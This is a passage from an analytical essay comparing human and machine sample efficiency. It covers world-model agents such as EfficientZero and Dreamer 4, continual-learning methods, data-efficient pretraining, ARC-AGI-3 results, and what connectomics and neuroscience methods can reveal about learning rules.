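All these methods do extra computation for each real step. When EfficientZero V2 controls a simulated robot, it predicts 32 states per decision, so 100,000 real decisions involve 3.2 million predicted states, not counting any re-analysis. TD-MPC2 performs about equally well but predicts 9,216 states per decision.

Learners without a world model can also trade computation for sample efficiency. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. The interquartile mean score, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the results, rose from 0.84 to 0.96, but the computation needed went up about eightfold. Making one network five times as large instead took 14 times as much computation and lowered the score to 0.72.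 Chen and colleagues found that reusing data through more updates per step helped up to a point and then often did harm, and that the best number of updates differed from game to game.

The amount of computation needed to improve sample efficiency varies, however. According to Wang and colleagues, EfficientZero V2 gets its higher score with a smaller network and fewer updates per step than BBF. The total computation can also be small. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports about three and a half hours of training per game on a machine with consumer graphics cards.

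Byrnes objects to calling such systems sample-efficient in comparison with people. His example is AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which played 40 million games against itself. If AlphaZero could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, he would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million as a very important fact about how it learns.

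Whether he is right depends on the purpose of the count. A company has good reason to count mainly real practice, since imagined practice doesn't wear out its robots. But someone who wants to know whether the brain has a better learning algorithm should count imagined practice too. A person who spent three hours going over a game afterward, at one imagined move per second, would add fewer than 11,000 moves to the real ones, compared with the 3.2 million states above. If that is roughly all the extra practice a brain gets, then it learns from much less experience, both real and imagined, and neither EfficientZero nor Dreamer is evidence that engineers are getting close to its method.

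A reader replied to Byrnes that the brain may run many simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes does not find this plausible. My comparison is crude anyway, because a single human thought may replace thousands of imagined steps. Somebody planning a trip thinks "take the train" without picturing every leg movement. The same reader called this ability to plan in long steps crucial to human sample efficiency and knew of few designs that let a learner use it. The reader thought EfficientZero came closest, but not very close.

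### Diamonds without playing

Dreamer 4 is the extreme case of this exchange because it learns to play Minecraft without access to the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The recordings came from paid human players and included their mouse movements and key presses.

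Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict the video from the actions. Then it learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict when a task has succeeded. Finally, the policy trains inside the model, which generates video of what would happen and supplies the rewards. A penalty keeps the policy from straying too far from what the players did, where the model's predictions would be less accurate.

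Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron one in 29%, but found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven games. No agent had previously found diamonds after learning from recordings alone. An earlier agent from OpenAI learned from 270,000 hours of video and rarely got past making sticks. Practice in the model helped most with the hardest steps, where there are the fewest examples to imitate.

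Still, Dreamer 4 had considerable help. It learned from recordings of people who already knew how to play, and the recordings were marked at the points where the players achieved something. During the test, a fixed sequence of prompts specified which item to get next. A beginner with a guidebook has similar help but does not need thousands of hours of other people's play.

The more promising result is that the model needs a record of the players' actions for only a small part of the video. Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but withheld most of the actions, and scored each model on a scale from 0% (a model that had seen no actions) to 100% (one that had seen them all). With 100 hours of actions, the model scored 85% on a measure of pixel accuracy and 100% on a measure of visual structure. With 10 hours, it scored 53% and 75%. In another test, the model saw actions only from Minecraft's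 ordinary world, and still scored 76% and 80% in two strange regions that it had seen only in video without actions. These figures measure how well the model predicts video and don't directly measure its ability to find diamonds. But if they hold up outside Minecraft, a robot could learn most of what it needs from ordinary video and require only a little practice with its own body.

Training took a lot of computation, using between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised AI chips to produce a model with 2 billion weights and a memory of less than ten seconds of play.

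### LeCun's and Silver's programmes

Yann LeCun shares this hope but doubts that a model should generate video. In a 2022 position paper, he argued that most of the detail in a scene, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is impossible to predict and useless to know. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), encodes both the present and the future as states and tries to predict the future state from the present one instead of generating video. EfficientZero's comparison of states works on a similar principle. The encoding may discard important details too, since even a model that has to draw the scene can easily lose small objects, as with the vanishing ball in Pong.

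LeCun's group at Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from just 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To plan, it predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses the ones predicted to come closest to a picture of the goal. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, picking up a cup and putting it somewhere else with about 80% success. Each action took around 16 seconds to plan. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models of this general kind.

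David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and helped create MuZero. In a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", he and Richard Sutton argued that AI systems have nearly exhausted what they can learn from human data and must learn from the results of their own actions. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised about $1.1 billion in 2026. It aims to build a learner that discovers knowledge for itself, from motor skills to scientific ideas.

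Silver could succeed without a sample-efficient algorithm, by giving a learner vast amounts of easily generated simulated experience. The result might still need far more practice than a person. AlphaZero, which also learned from its own experience, needed 40 million games.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Silver and former colleagues at DeepMind used a program to search for a reinforcement learning rule by testing candidates on a large population of agents. The rule it found outperformed hand-designed methods, including MuZero, on the standard set of 57 Atari games. That result relied on plentiful data, but engineers could also rank candidate rules by how little data they need. A highly sample-efficient algorithm might then come from machine learning without any person having thought of it.

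### What these systems owe to brain research

The idea of a world model came from psychology and is older than machine learning. In 1943 Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small-scale mental model of reality and use it to try out alternatives. In the following years Edward Tolman argued that rats learn maps of mazes, partly because rats that had explored a maze without any reward quickly found food once it was added. Neither man used recordings from neurons. Around 1990 Sutton turned the idea into a working method called Dyna, which alternates real experience with practice in a learned model. The agents that Lu and colleagues tested still follow this pattern.

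Dreamer's value network trains by temporal-difference learning, which also has roots in psychology. The other techniques, including the experience replay behind re-analysis, come mostly from machine learning and statistics. EfficientZero's tree search grew out of computer Go, and its rule for choosing which moves to search further came from work on the multi-armed bandit problem, which is about choosing among slot machines. Its comparison of predicted and real states came from research on image recognition. Dreamer 4 is a transformer that generates video by gradually removing noise, as many image generators do. LeCun's position paper compares its modules with parts of the brain, such as the amygdala and the hippocampus, but takes no learning rule from them.

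Hassabis and colleagues hoped AI would borrow imagination and planning from the brain. Engineers have now built both to a degree, mostly from techniques they already had. Neuroscience deserves some credit for the goal, but it would be hard to argue that building any of these systems required a measurement of the brain.

### Whether the approach extends beyond games

The best evidence against a quick extension comes from simple games that are new to the program. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared 32 people with EfficientZero V2 and several language models that reason before answering. The games are written in the same description language as those in Tsividis and colleagues' experiments, and players have to discover the rules. EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more experience than people did to win a level for the first time. The reasoning models needed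 about as many steps as people did, without any change to their weights.

Once EfficientZero V2 had learned a level, though, it won again in a median of 40 steps, against 32 for people and 45 to 88 for the reasoning models. It has trouble discovering what a game is about, as it does on Private Eye. The reasoning models have a prior from pretraining. They also received the positions of objects as words and a hint about how such games tend to work, which makes the comparison a little unfair. The best of them solved 65% of levels, compared with 75% for people. These results still suggest that a good prior helps more in a new game than a good method for learning a world model from nothing.

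Combining the two is the obvious next step, but the LessWrong essay on the sample-efficiency gap points out that nobody has yet done it at scale. No one has demonstrated a world model that covers as much as a language model and is accurate enough to plan and train in. Such a model would be most useful where real trials are slow or expensive, as in running a business or a laboratory. Those areas also have the least recorded data on the results of actions, and often nobody can say exactly what the reward should be.

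I expect the approach to extend to much of robotics, where video is plentiful and people can specify goals with a picture or a sentence. I am less confident that it will extend to open-ended work. The median score on Atari 100k rose from 0.14 to 1.29 in about five years without new findings about the brain, so more progress of this kind seems likely. But current methods are still weak at exploring sensibly, planning in long steps and building models that are useful beyond the task at hand, and a bigger version of Dreamer or EfficientZero would not obviously fix any of these weaknesses.

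## Continual learning and language models trained on limited data

Most of the programs in the Atari tests learn one game each, so they never have to learn a second game without forgetting the first. People can take up tennis without forgetting how to cook. Language models can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a page of instructions, but they don't retain it in the next conversation. They also need to train on far more words than a child hears. Engineers have been working on both problems, mostly separately.

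### Why new learning erases old skills

Training changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current examples, even if older skills depend on them. Engineers call the resulting loss of skills catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose its output is w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂. In the old task, the output should be 1 for the inputs (1, 0), and in the new task it should be 0 for the inputs (1, 1).

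| | w₁ | w₂ | Old task (should be 1) | New task (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the old task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After then training on the new task alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on both together | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both inputs are 1 in the new task, so training lowers both weights by the same amount. This corrects the new answer but makes the old one wrong. The weights in the last row would get both right, but training on the new task alone does not favor them.

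Mixing old examples with new ones solves the problem, but it requires storing the old data and training on it again whenever there is something new to learn. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method from DeepMind, would also work here. The old task depends only on w₁, so the method would hold w₁ in place and let w₂ change. But a large network that has learned thousands of things may have few weights it can change without losing some of what it has learned.

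Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, call forgetting a natural consequence of compression, because a network of limited size has to discard some things to make room for others. That must be true of a full network, but the example shows that a network can also forget when it has plenty of room, so a better learning rule could greatly reduce forgetting before size becomes the limit.

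### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

When a transformer processes a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for every token. These numbers form an almost perfect record of the prompt, and the attention layers use all of them each time the model processes another token. The weights don't change, so the model doesn't overwrite what it learned in training. This is a large part of why a model can learn a new notation from one example.

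Keeping experience in the prompt has two drawbacks. The work for each new token grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so years of experience would require an impractical amount of computation. The model also loses the record once the prompt is gone. Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow what is happening now but can't form new long-term memories. Developers can have a model write notes and put them into later prompts, but this works better for facts than for skills, much as few people could learn to ride a bicycle from their own notes.

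Learning in the weights has the opposite strengths. A network's size stays fixed however much text it processes, so each new token takes the same amount of compute. But the network has to compress that text and may overwrite something useful. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues point out in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) that people also compress what they learn. You may not remember the first word of a lecture from years ago, but you may still have the intuition you got from it.

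### End-to-end test-time training

Tandon and colleagues built a transformer that goes on training while it reads a prompt. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens or so, and it has to store anything older in its weights. After each stretch of about 1,000 tokens, it checks how well it predicted them and makes one adjustment:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the prediction error over the stretch)

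The gradient measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and η sets the step size. A prompt of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. The updates change only feedforward layers, which process each token separately, and only those in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also has a second feedforward layer that stays frozen to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

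Updating an ordinary model in this way doesn't help much, because its weights weren't trained to be updated like this. So during the original training, Tandon and colleagues treat each text as if it were a prompt. They run all the updates, measure the errors along the way, and then adjust the *starting* weights so that the errors would have been smaller. In effect, the model learns how to learn from a text. This training is slow because it requires calculating gradients of gradients.

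The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. On unseen books, the new method predicted the text slightly better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. It also processed the longest prompts 2.7 times as fast. Two other designs that use a fixed amount of computation per token, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind full attention as the texts got longer.

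The improvement in prediction is small. In a smaller model reading 8,000 tokens, the error fell from 2.827 to 2.805. Most of the advantage over full attention comes early in the text, and some of it appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has made any updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights predict these tokens better because they don't have to be good at everything that might come later. If so, part of the gain doesn't come from what the model learns from the prompt.

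They also hid a passkey in a long text and asked for it back.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share inside the attention window | Found by the new method | Found by full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 99% |

The new method found the passkey about as often as it would have if it could only find passkeys inside the window. The updated weights seem to have kept almost no passkeys. Tandon and colleagues expected something like this, since compression leaves out details that look irrelevant. A person reading a novel might also forget a random code, but they could decide to memorize it.

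Training is 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens, which is a serious drawback because most pretraining uses short texts. The model also returns to its starting weights for each new text. By Behrouz and colleagues' definition, this is still in-context learning, because the model doesn't keep what it learned after the prompt. Tandon and colleagues have found a way to absorb a long document with less computation, but they have not tested whether a model could accumulate skills over months.

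### Nested Learning and the brain

Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, try to make a model retain some of what it learns longer than the rest. They replace a transformer's usual feedforward block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. In a hypothetical example, the first block might update every 500 tokens, the second every 2,000 and the third every 8,000. The first block adapts fastest, and if it overwrites something useful, a slower block may still have it. In some versions, the slower blocks also help set the starting weights of the faster ones, so the model can partly recover a lost skill.

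Their full design, called Hope, puts this chain after a memory module that adjusts itself as it processes input. The module produces its own training targets and sets the size of its updates.

To test for forgetting, they converted existing Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights to use the chain, and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort customer queries and encyclopedia abstracts into categories, which were introduced in sequence. On all three datasets, the converted models beat ordinary prompting, elastic weight consolidation and a method that relies on a separate learner.

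In a second, more revealing experiment, the models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English. Ordinary prompting worked when a model had to learn only one of them, but when it learned both in turn, its performance fell to roughly what it could do from pretraining alone. With both languages, the version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched what prompting had achieved with one, and versions with fewer levels did worse. This is good evidence that updating at several speeds reduces forgetting, though the models learned only two languages in sequence.

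Hope also did well as an ordinary language model. With 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, it averaged 58.0% on a set of mostly common-sense tests, against 53.4% for a transformer and 56.8% for Titans, an earlier design by some of the same researchers. Full attention was still better at exact recall. The transformer found a number in a text of 16,000 tokens 94% of the time, against 78% for Hope.

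Behrouz and colleagues say neuroscience motivated their work, and they discuss it at length. The brain has fast rhythms, such as gamma waves at 30 to 150 cycles per second, and slow ones below 8 cycles per second that help consolidate memories. Children who lose half their brain to surgery can go on to lead largely normal lives, which suggests that brain tissue is flexible and fairly uniform.

Very little of this neuroscience appears in the equations. The intervals between updates are numbers of tokens that the engineers chose by experiment, and have no connection with the frequencies of brainwaves. Brainwaves are in any case rhythms of activity, not schedules for changing synapses. The blocks learn by gradient descent. Behrouz and colleagues use the argument from surgery to support a claim that different parts of a network are mathematically alike, but that claim rests on algebra and doesn't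 depend on evidence from the brain. They also describe how the brain replays memories during sleep, but leave this out of their design.

In their own experiments, the researchers removed parts of Hope one at a time and measured its perplexity, a score for prediction error where lower is better. Removing the chain of blocks raised perplexity from 12.24 to 13.04. Removing their modified form of gradient descent raised it to 13.41, and fixing the part of the memory module that produces its "values" raised it to 13.90. The chain of blocks, which has the closest link to the brain, was therefore one of the less important parts for ordinary language modelling. It may matter more for continual learning, its main purpose, where adding levels clearly helped.

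This inspiration is loose, and engineers had other routes to the idea. Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut proposed combining fast and slow weights in 1987. Tandon and colleagues kept one layer fixed and let another change simply to protect what the model already knew. They mention the resemblance to biological memory only in their conclusion.

Neither method has eliminated forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues write that it is not "solved" in general, and call their work a roadmap.

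### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Even a model that never forgot anything would need a lot of text to begin with. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* that ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, although many documents are about the same thing. For example, when a paper introduces an algorithm and a program implements it, the two documents share an idea that neither states in full.

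Their method first finds pairs of similar documents in the training set. It then trains a model to write the second document of a pair from the first, and uses that model to write new documents based on the whole collection. From a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, for example, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines. Finally, the method trains a new model on the real and synthetic documents together. No stronger model supplies knowledge, so any improvement must come from using the same text better.

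In the smaller of two main experiments, a model with 3 billion weights had a training budget of 200 billion tokens but only 10 billion tokens of real text. The baseline model trained on the real text 20 times. A third model, the "oracle", trained on 200 billion distinct tokens.

| Training budget | Baseline accuracy | Gain from synthetic text | Gain for the oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
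| 200 billion tokens | 47.66% | 2.32 points | 5.54 points | 42% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 55.35% | 0.84 points | 1.73 points | 48% |

The LessWrong essay on the sample-efficiency gap puts the best result at roughly 60%, including experiments with a model of 6 billion weights.

Recovering half of the benefit of 20 times more data is a smaller gain in sample efficiency than it sounds. Repeated text stays almost as useful as new text for up to four passes, so a model that went through 50 billion tokens four times should nearly match the oracle. Five times as much real text would therefore bring almost the whole gain. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, recovering 42% of the gain is like having about twice as much text (5^0.42 ≈ 2), and recovering 60% is like having 2.6 times as much. In the larger experiment, the oracle had less than 20 times as much text, because Yang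 and colleagues had only 482 billion suitable tokens.

About 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real ones, though the rate fell to 9% in the larger experiment. The models in each comparison trained on equal numbers of tokens, but that count excludes the computation needed to find the pairs and write the new documents.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on meaningless data before training them on language. The data came from cellular automata, which are grids where each cell repeatedly changes according to the state of its neighbours. They generated many grids, each with its own randomly chosen rule, and trained the models to predict what came next. To predict well, a model has to infer the rule from the earlier steps and then apply it.

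After training on only 164 million tokens of automata data, models with 400 million to 3 billion weights learned language up to 1.6 times as fast and in the end predicted it up to 6% better. The LessWrong essay gives a speedup of 1.4 to 1.6 times. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, ten times as much data, helped less. Most of the benefit seems to be in the attention layers, since it largely disappeared when the researchers reset them. Training on automata apparently gives a model a useful prior about how to find patterns, which saves both data and computation.

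It is unclear how reliable this is. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites one follow-up, on several languages, titled *Instability of LLM pre-pretraining: It doesn't always help*. Another, judging by its title, found that the benefit persists at scale, "but not as a grammatical prior".

The largest gain comes from much simpler techniques. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. A bigger network trained on the same text many times eventually memorizes it. They prevented this with weight decay, a decades-old technique that steadily pulls every weight toward zero, and found that the best setting was 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, another decades-old technique. They estimated that the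 combination would need about a fifth as much data as standard methods if there were no limit on the size or number of models.

### ARC-AGI-3

None of these experiments compares machines with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, designed a test that does. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expresses the hope that the test's scoring will allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn from their actions.

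The foundation describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, with no instructions. The player must work out what the buttons do, what it controls on the screen and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), the test has 25 public games with 183 levels in total, and another 110 games that the organizers keep private so that developers can't train on them.

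The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the player took, compared with a typical person playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

If people need 50 actions to finish a level and a program needs 100, the program scores 25%. If it needs 500, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing. A program that beats the human figure can score up to 115% for a level, but no more than 100% for a game. Later levels count for more than early ones. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level counts as an action. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game affect the score, so a program can write itself a simulator and plan for hours between moves.

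The best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (This figure is from the paper's April revision; the original version gave a best score of 0.37%, by a Google model.) The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model in September, the latter in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. No higher comparable score seems to have appeared by early October.

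The formula squares the ratio, which exaggerates the change in efficiency. A program that finished every level would score 62.7% if it used 26% more actions than people on each, 30.16% if it used 82% more, and 0.50% if it used 14 times as many. The early models probably scored so low mainly because they left most levels unfinished. Even so, the improvement is remarkable for six months.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model sees and remembers. The 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, while the 99.9% came from one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long context. The difference between 0.50% and 99.9% therefore reflects a change of software as well as a change of model, and the foundation uses 62.7% for comparisons.

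The two September scores differed even though the model's weights were presumably the same in both runs, so most of what it lacked on the Standard harness must have been a good way to handle its growing record of the game. Better bookkeeping provided that without a new learning algorithm.

Difficulty with perception may also explain some of the early failures, which may have had little to do with slow learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes success on the test to perception more than planning. A person sees shapes at once, while a language model may receive them as 4,096 numbers.

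The test's scores show only that a model with an enormous amount of pretraining can learn a small new game in about as many actions as a person, with no limit on how long it thinks. The scoring doesn't penalize the model for its pretraining, and the test doesn't require it to retain what it learns. A person who played all 135 games over a month would develop habits and skills that helped with the next one, but a model with frozen weights would start the next game no better prepared unless somebody gave it notes.

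### One algorithm or many improvements

After the earlier corrections, people are still perhaps 100 times more sample-efficient than language models at learning from text. Cellular automata reduce the data needed by a factor of about 1.6 at best, synthetic documents by about 2, and heavy regularization with averaging by about 5. Together they would probably reduce it by a factor of 3 to 10, leaving people ahead by a factor of 10 to 30. Multiplying the three factors gives 16, which would leave a gap of about 6, but this is too optimistic because the methods overlap, nobody has shown that they work in combination, and some of the benefit of averaging comes from size, which the earlier corrections already included.

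The evidence so far favours many partial improvements over a single discovery. These improvements deal with different problems, such as memory, reuse of data and the starting prior, and almost all came from machine learning. On ARC-AGI-3, models from two rival companies made large gains within a few weeks of each other, which would be surprising if the gains depended on one secret discovery.

But researchers who look for partial improvements will tend to find them, whether or not a single better algorithm exists. Most of these methods also use more computation on each example, which Byrnes considers irrelevant when comparing machines with people. A commenter on the same essay mentions that people seek the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, which fixed training texts don't allow. A learner that did this well, and stored what it learned in its weights, might need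 far less data than any of these models.

Progress could speed up even if it has been slow so far. Another commenter argues that nobody has yet invented a prototype of such a learner that needs only scaling up, but that somebody could at any time. The leading developers might then adopt it within a year, as they did in 2025 with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

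## What brain data can reveal about a learning algorithm

The brain is already a highly sample-efficient learner, so neuroscientists might find the algorithm by studying it. But most of the data they can collect describe what a brain has learned. Inferring the learning procedure from those data is a separate problem, which nobody has solved for the cortex.

### From a wiring map to a learning rule

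Byrnes argued in 2023 that measuring the connections of the cortex is mostly like reading a trained network's weights, which give only indirect information about the learning rule that set them. He expected better maps of these connections, called connectomes, to help only slightly with finding that rule. He guessed that researchers had already published hundreds of thousands of papers on how the cortex is structured. A connectome also leaves out things that may matter, such as which genes are active in each cell and which chemicals drift between neurons outside the synapses.

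Someone who had only a finished artificial network might be unable to tell which learning rule had produced it. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025), for example, relies on the fact that the same weights work the same way whether a network learned by backpropagation or by predictive coding, a rule with roots in brain science. Engineers can therefore switch from one rule to the other partway through training and keep the weights.

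The largest combined map of structure and activity in the cortex has a similar problem. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the reconstruction, which covers about a cubic millimetre and contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

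Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used this map to compare pairs of connected neurons with pairs that weren't connected even though their branches passed within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other. Connected neurons tended to respond more similarly to the videos, as one would expect if the brain follows Hebb's idea that neurons strengthen their connections when they are active together. But the researchers also used gradient descent to train an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, and it developed the same pattern at about the same strength. The finding is consistent with both rules, so it can't be used to choose between them.

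The effect is also weak in some cases. Among 6,608 connected pairs of neurons, the correlation between response similarity and synapse size was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. These pairs include only 148 sending neurons, because people have to correct the computer's tracing of each long, thin axon by hand.

A learning rule describes how connections change, but a map of dead tissue shows them at only one moment. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) notes that no technology can yet show how synapse placement and connectivity change as an animal learns. The paper's model used backpropagation to learn where to put synapses on a neuron's branches. The brain probably can't run backpropagation. If backpropagation still produces brain-like clusters, then finding such clusters in a brain reveals little about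 the brain's own learning rule.

Wiring keeps some traces of learning. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues found that when one neuron in a rat's hippocampus makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron, the synapses are almost the same size. Both synapses have had the same activity, so activity probably helps to set their size. This excludes a few candidate learning rules, but many others depend on activity.

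Neuroscientists can get further when they already have a good idea of the learning rule. They have a complete map of a fruit fly's brain, and *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) uses it to build a simulated fly that learns to avoid smells. The paper adds a learning rule to the wiring in the map. Punishment activates certain dopamine neurons, and their dopamine changes the synapses that link smells to approach or avoidance. After 30 trials with one odour, the simulated fly's avoidance signal for it had risen by about 11 spikes per second, and by less than 1.5 for two other odours. Decades of experiments on how flies learn smells had suggested this rule, but nobody has a comparable account of how the cortex learns.

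### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Perhaps better analysis could find an algorithm in the data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502. This chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed it, worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, and written a simulator that reproduces the state of every one. Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulator and treated the transistors as neurons.

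| Method | What it recovered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups that store digital state, invert signals or control registers | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games | Some removals stopped only one game, but no transistor is specialised for a game |
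| Matching activity to the screen | Some transistors track the brightness of the latest pixel | These transistors don't directly control brightness |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing which regions predict others | The registers (small memory stores) affect the accumulator, which holds results | It missed influence in the other direction in one game |
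| Summarising all activity in six patterns | The chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory | It didn't explain what the chip does with an instruction |

The methods did find real things, but they missed the organisation that electrical engineering students learn: the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, using adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording had perfect data and could do any experiment they liked, so a lack of data can't explain why the methods missed this.

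This result is only partly relevant to learning. The chip doesn't learn, and the games it runs are programs stored elsewhere, so the experiment couldn't test whether someone could recover a learning rule. Jonas and Kording also simulated only the chip's start-up, which uses a narrow range of its functions. They called their use of the methods naïve, and a real laboratory would follow up a strange result with a new experiment. On the other hand, brains are much larger and noisier than the chip, and neuroscientists know far less about their parts. Jonas and Kording still think connectomes have some use. The simulator depended on the chip's wiring map, but it didn't explain the chip by itself.

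### Whether theory has to come first

Jonas and Kording suggest that someone who understood binary arithmetic might be able to look for an adder and find it. Gershman argues more generally that principles are not apparent from measurements alone, so a researcher needs to know what sort of structure to look for. An algorithm for analysing data doesn't remove the problem, he says, because a person still has to interpret its output. He points out that many of the most useful theories in neurobiology came from other fields. For example, information theory inspired explanations of how the senses encode signals efficiently, and the physics of large collections of particles inspired models of memory.

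One reply is that inspiration from biology will always be loose because nobody can copy every detail. Gershman agrees, but he thinks this makes the idea of inspiration almost empty. Researchers still have to choose which details to keep, and he doesn't see how they could do that without a computational theory.

This is a strong argument against expecting a bigger dataset to produce the algorithm by itself, but a weaker one against neuroscience, since many people who develop theories of learning work in neuroscience departments and a theory can be useful before it is complete. It also implies that brain data are most likely to help people who already have several candidate algorithms and need to choose among them. Gershman recommends using the brain this way, as an extra benchmark when the usual tests don't separate good methods from bad ones.

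Byrnes accepts that brains may be hopelessly complicated in detail, but argues that engineers can ignore most of that detail. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, his example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls stomach movements in lobsters and other crustaceans. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. Yet all it does is produce a rhythm, which an engineer could program in one line of code. Byrnes thinks that if a circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and program it their own way. He is most confident of this for the cortex, and much less so for the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct may exist because it happened to help in 500 unrelated situations.

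This argument is right about how much an engineer needs to know, but it is less informative about how hard that is to find out. The rhythm of the stomach neurons is easy to see, and people have long known how to make rhythms. It is also easy to see that the cortex learns quickly, but knowing this doesn't give an engineer the code. The engineer needs to know something in between, such as what determines which synapses in the cortex change. Jonas and Kording thought that people might guess the right model if the brain is simple, but that guessing and testing might never find it if the brain isn't. So the value of brain data depends partly on whether Byrnes is right that intelligence has a simple core.

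### Candidate rules for credit assignment

For credit assignment, at least, there are candidate algorithms to test against brain data. Backpropagation is an unlikely candidate, partly because it needs feedback pathways that mirror the forward ones (*Local processors*, a review of computation in the branches of neurons). The alternatives rely more on signals available at each synapse.

In predictive coding, each layer of a network predicts the activity of the next, and the network learns from the mismatches. Suppose an input of 1 feeds a middle unit, which feeds an output, and both connections have strength 1. The output is 1 but should have been 3. Predictive coding holds the output at 3 and lets the middle unit settle at the value that minimizes the sum of the squared mismatches, which is 2. This leaves a mismatch of 1 on each side of the middle unit, so the error has spread back to the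 first connection. Each connection then changes according to the activity and the mismatch at its own ends. The usual version still assumes that backward connections have the same strengths as the forward ones, so it removes only some of the objections to backpropagation.

Equilibrium propagation lets the network settle twice. It first settles freely, and then again while something nudges its output slightly toward the right answer. The connection between units i and j changes by

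change in wᵢⱼ ∝ (1/β) × [(aᵢ × aⱼ) nudged − (aᵢ × aⱼ) free]

where a is a unit's activity and β is the strength of the nudge. If two units are more active together when the output is closer to correct, their connection gets stronger.

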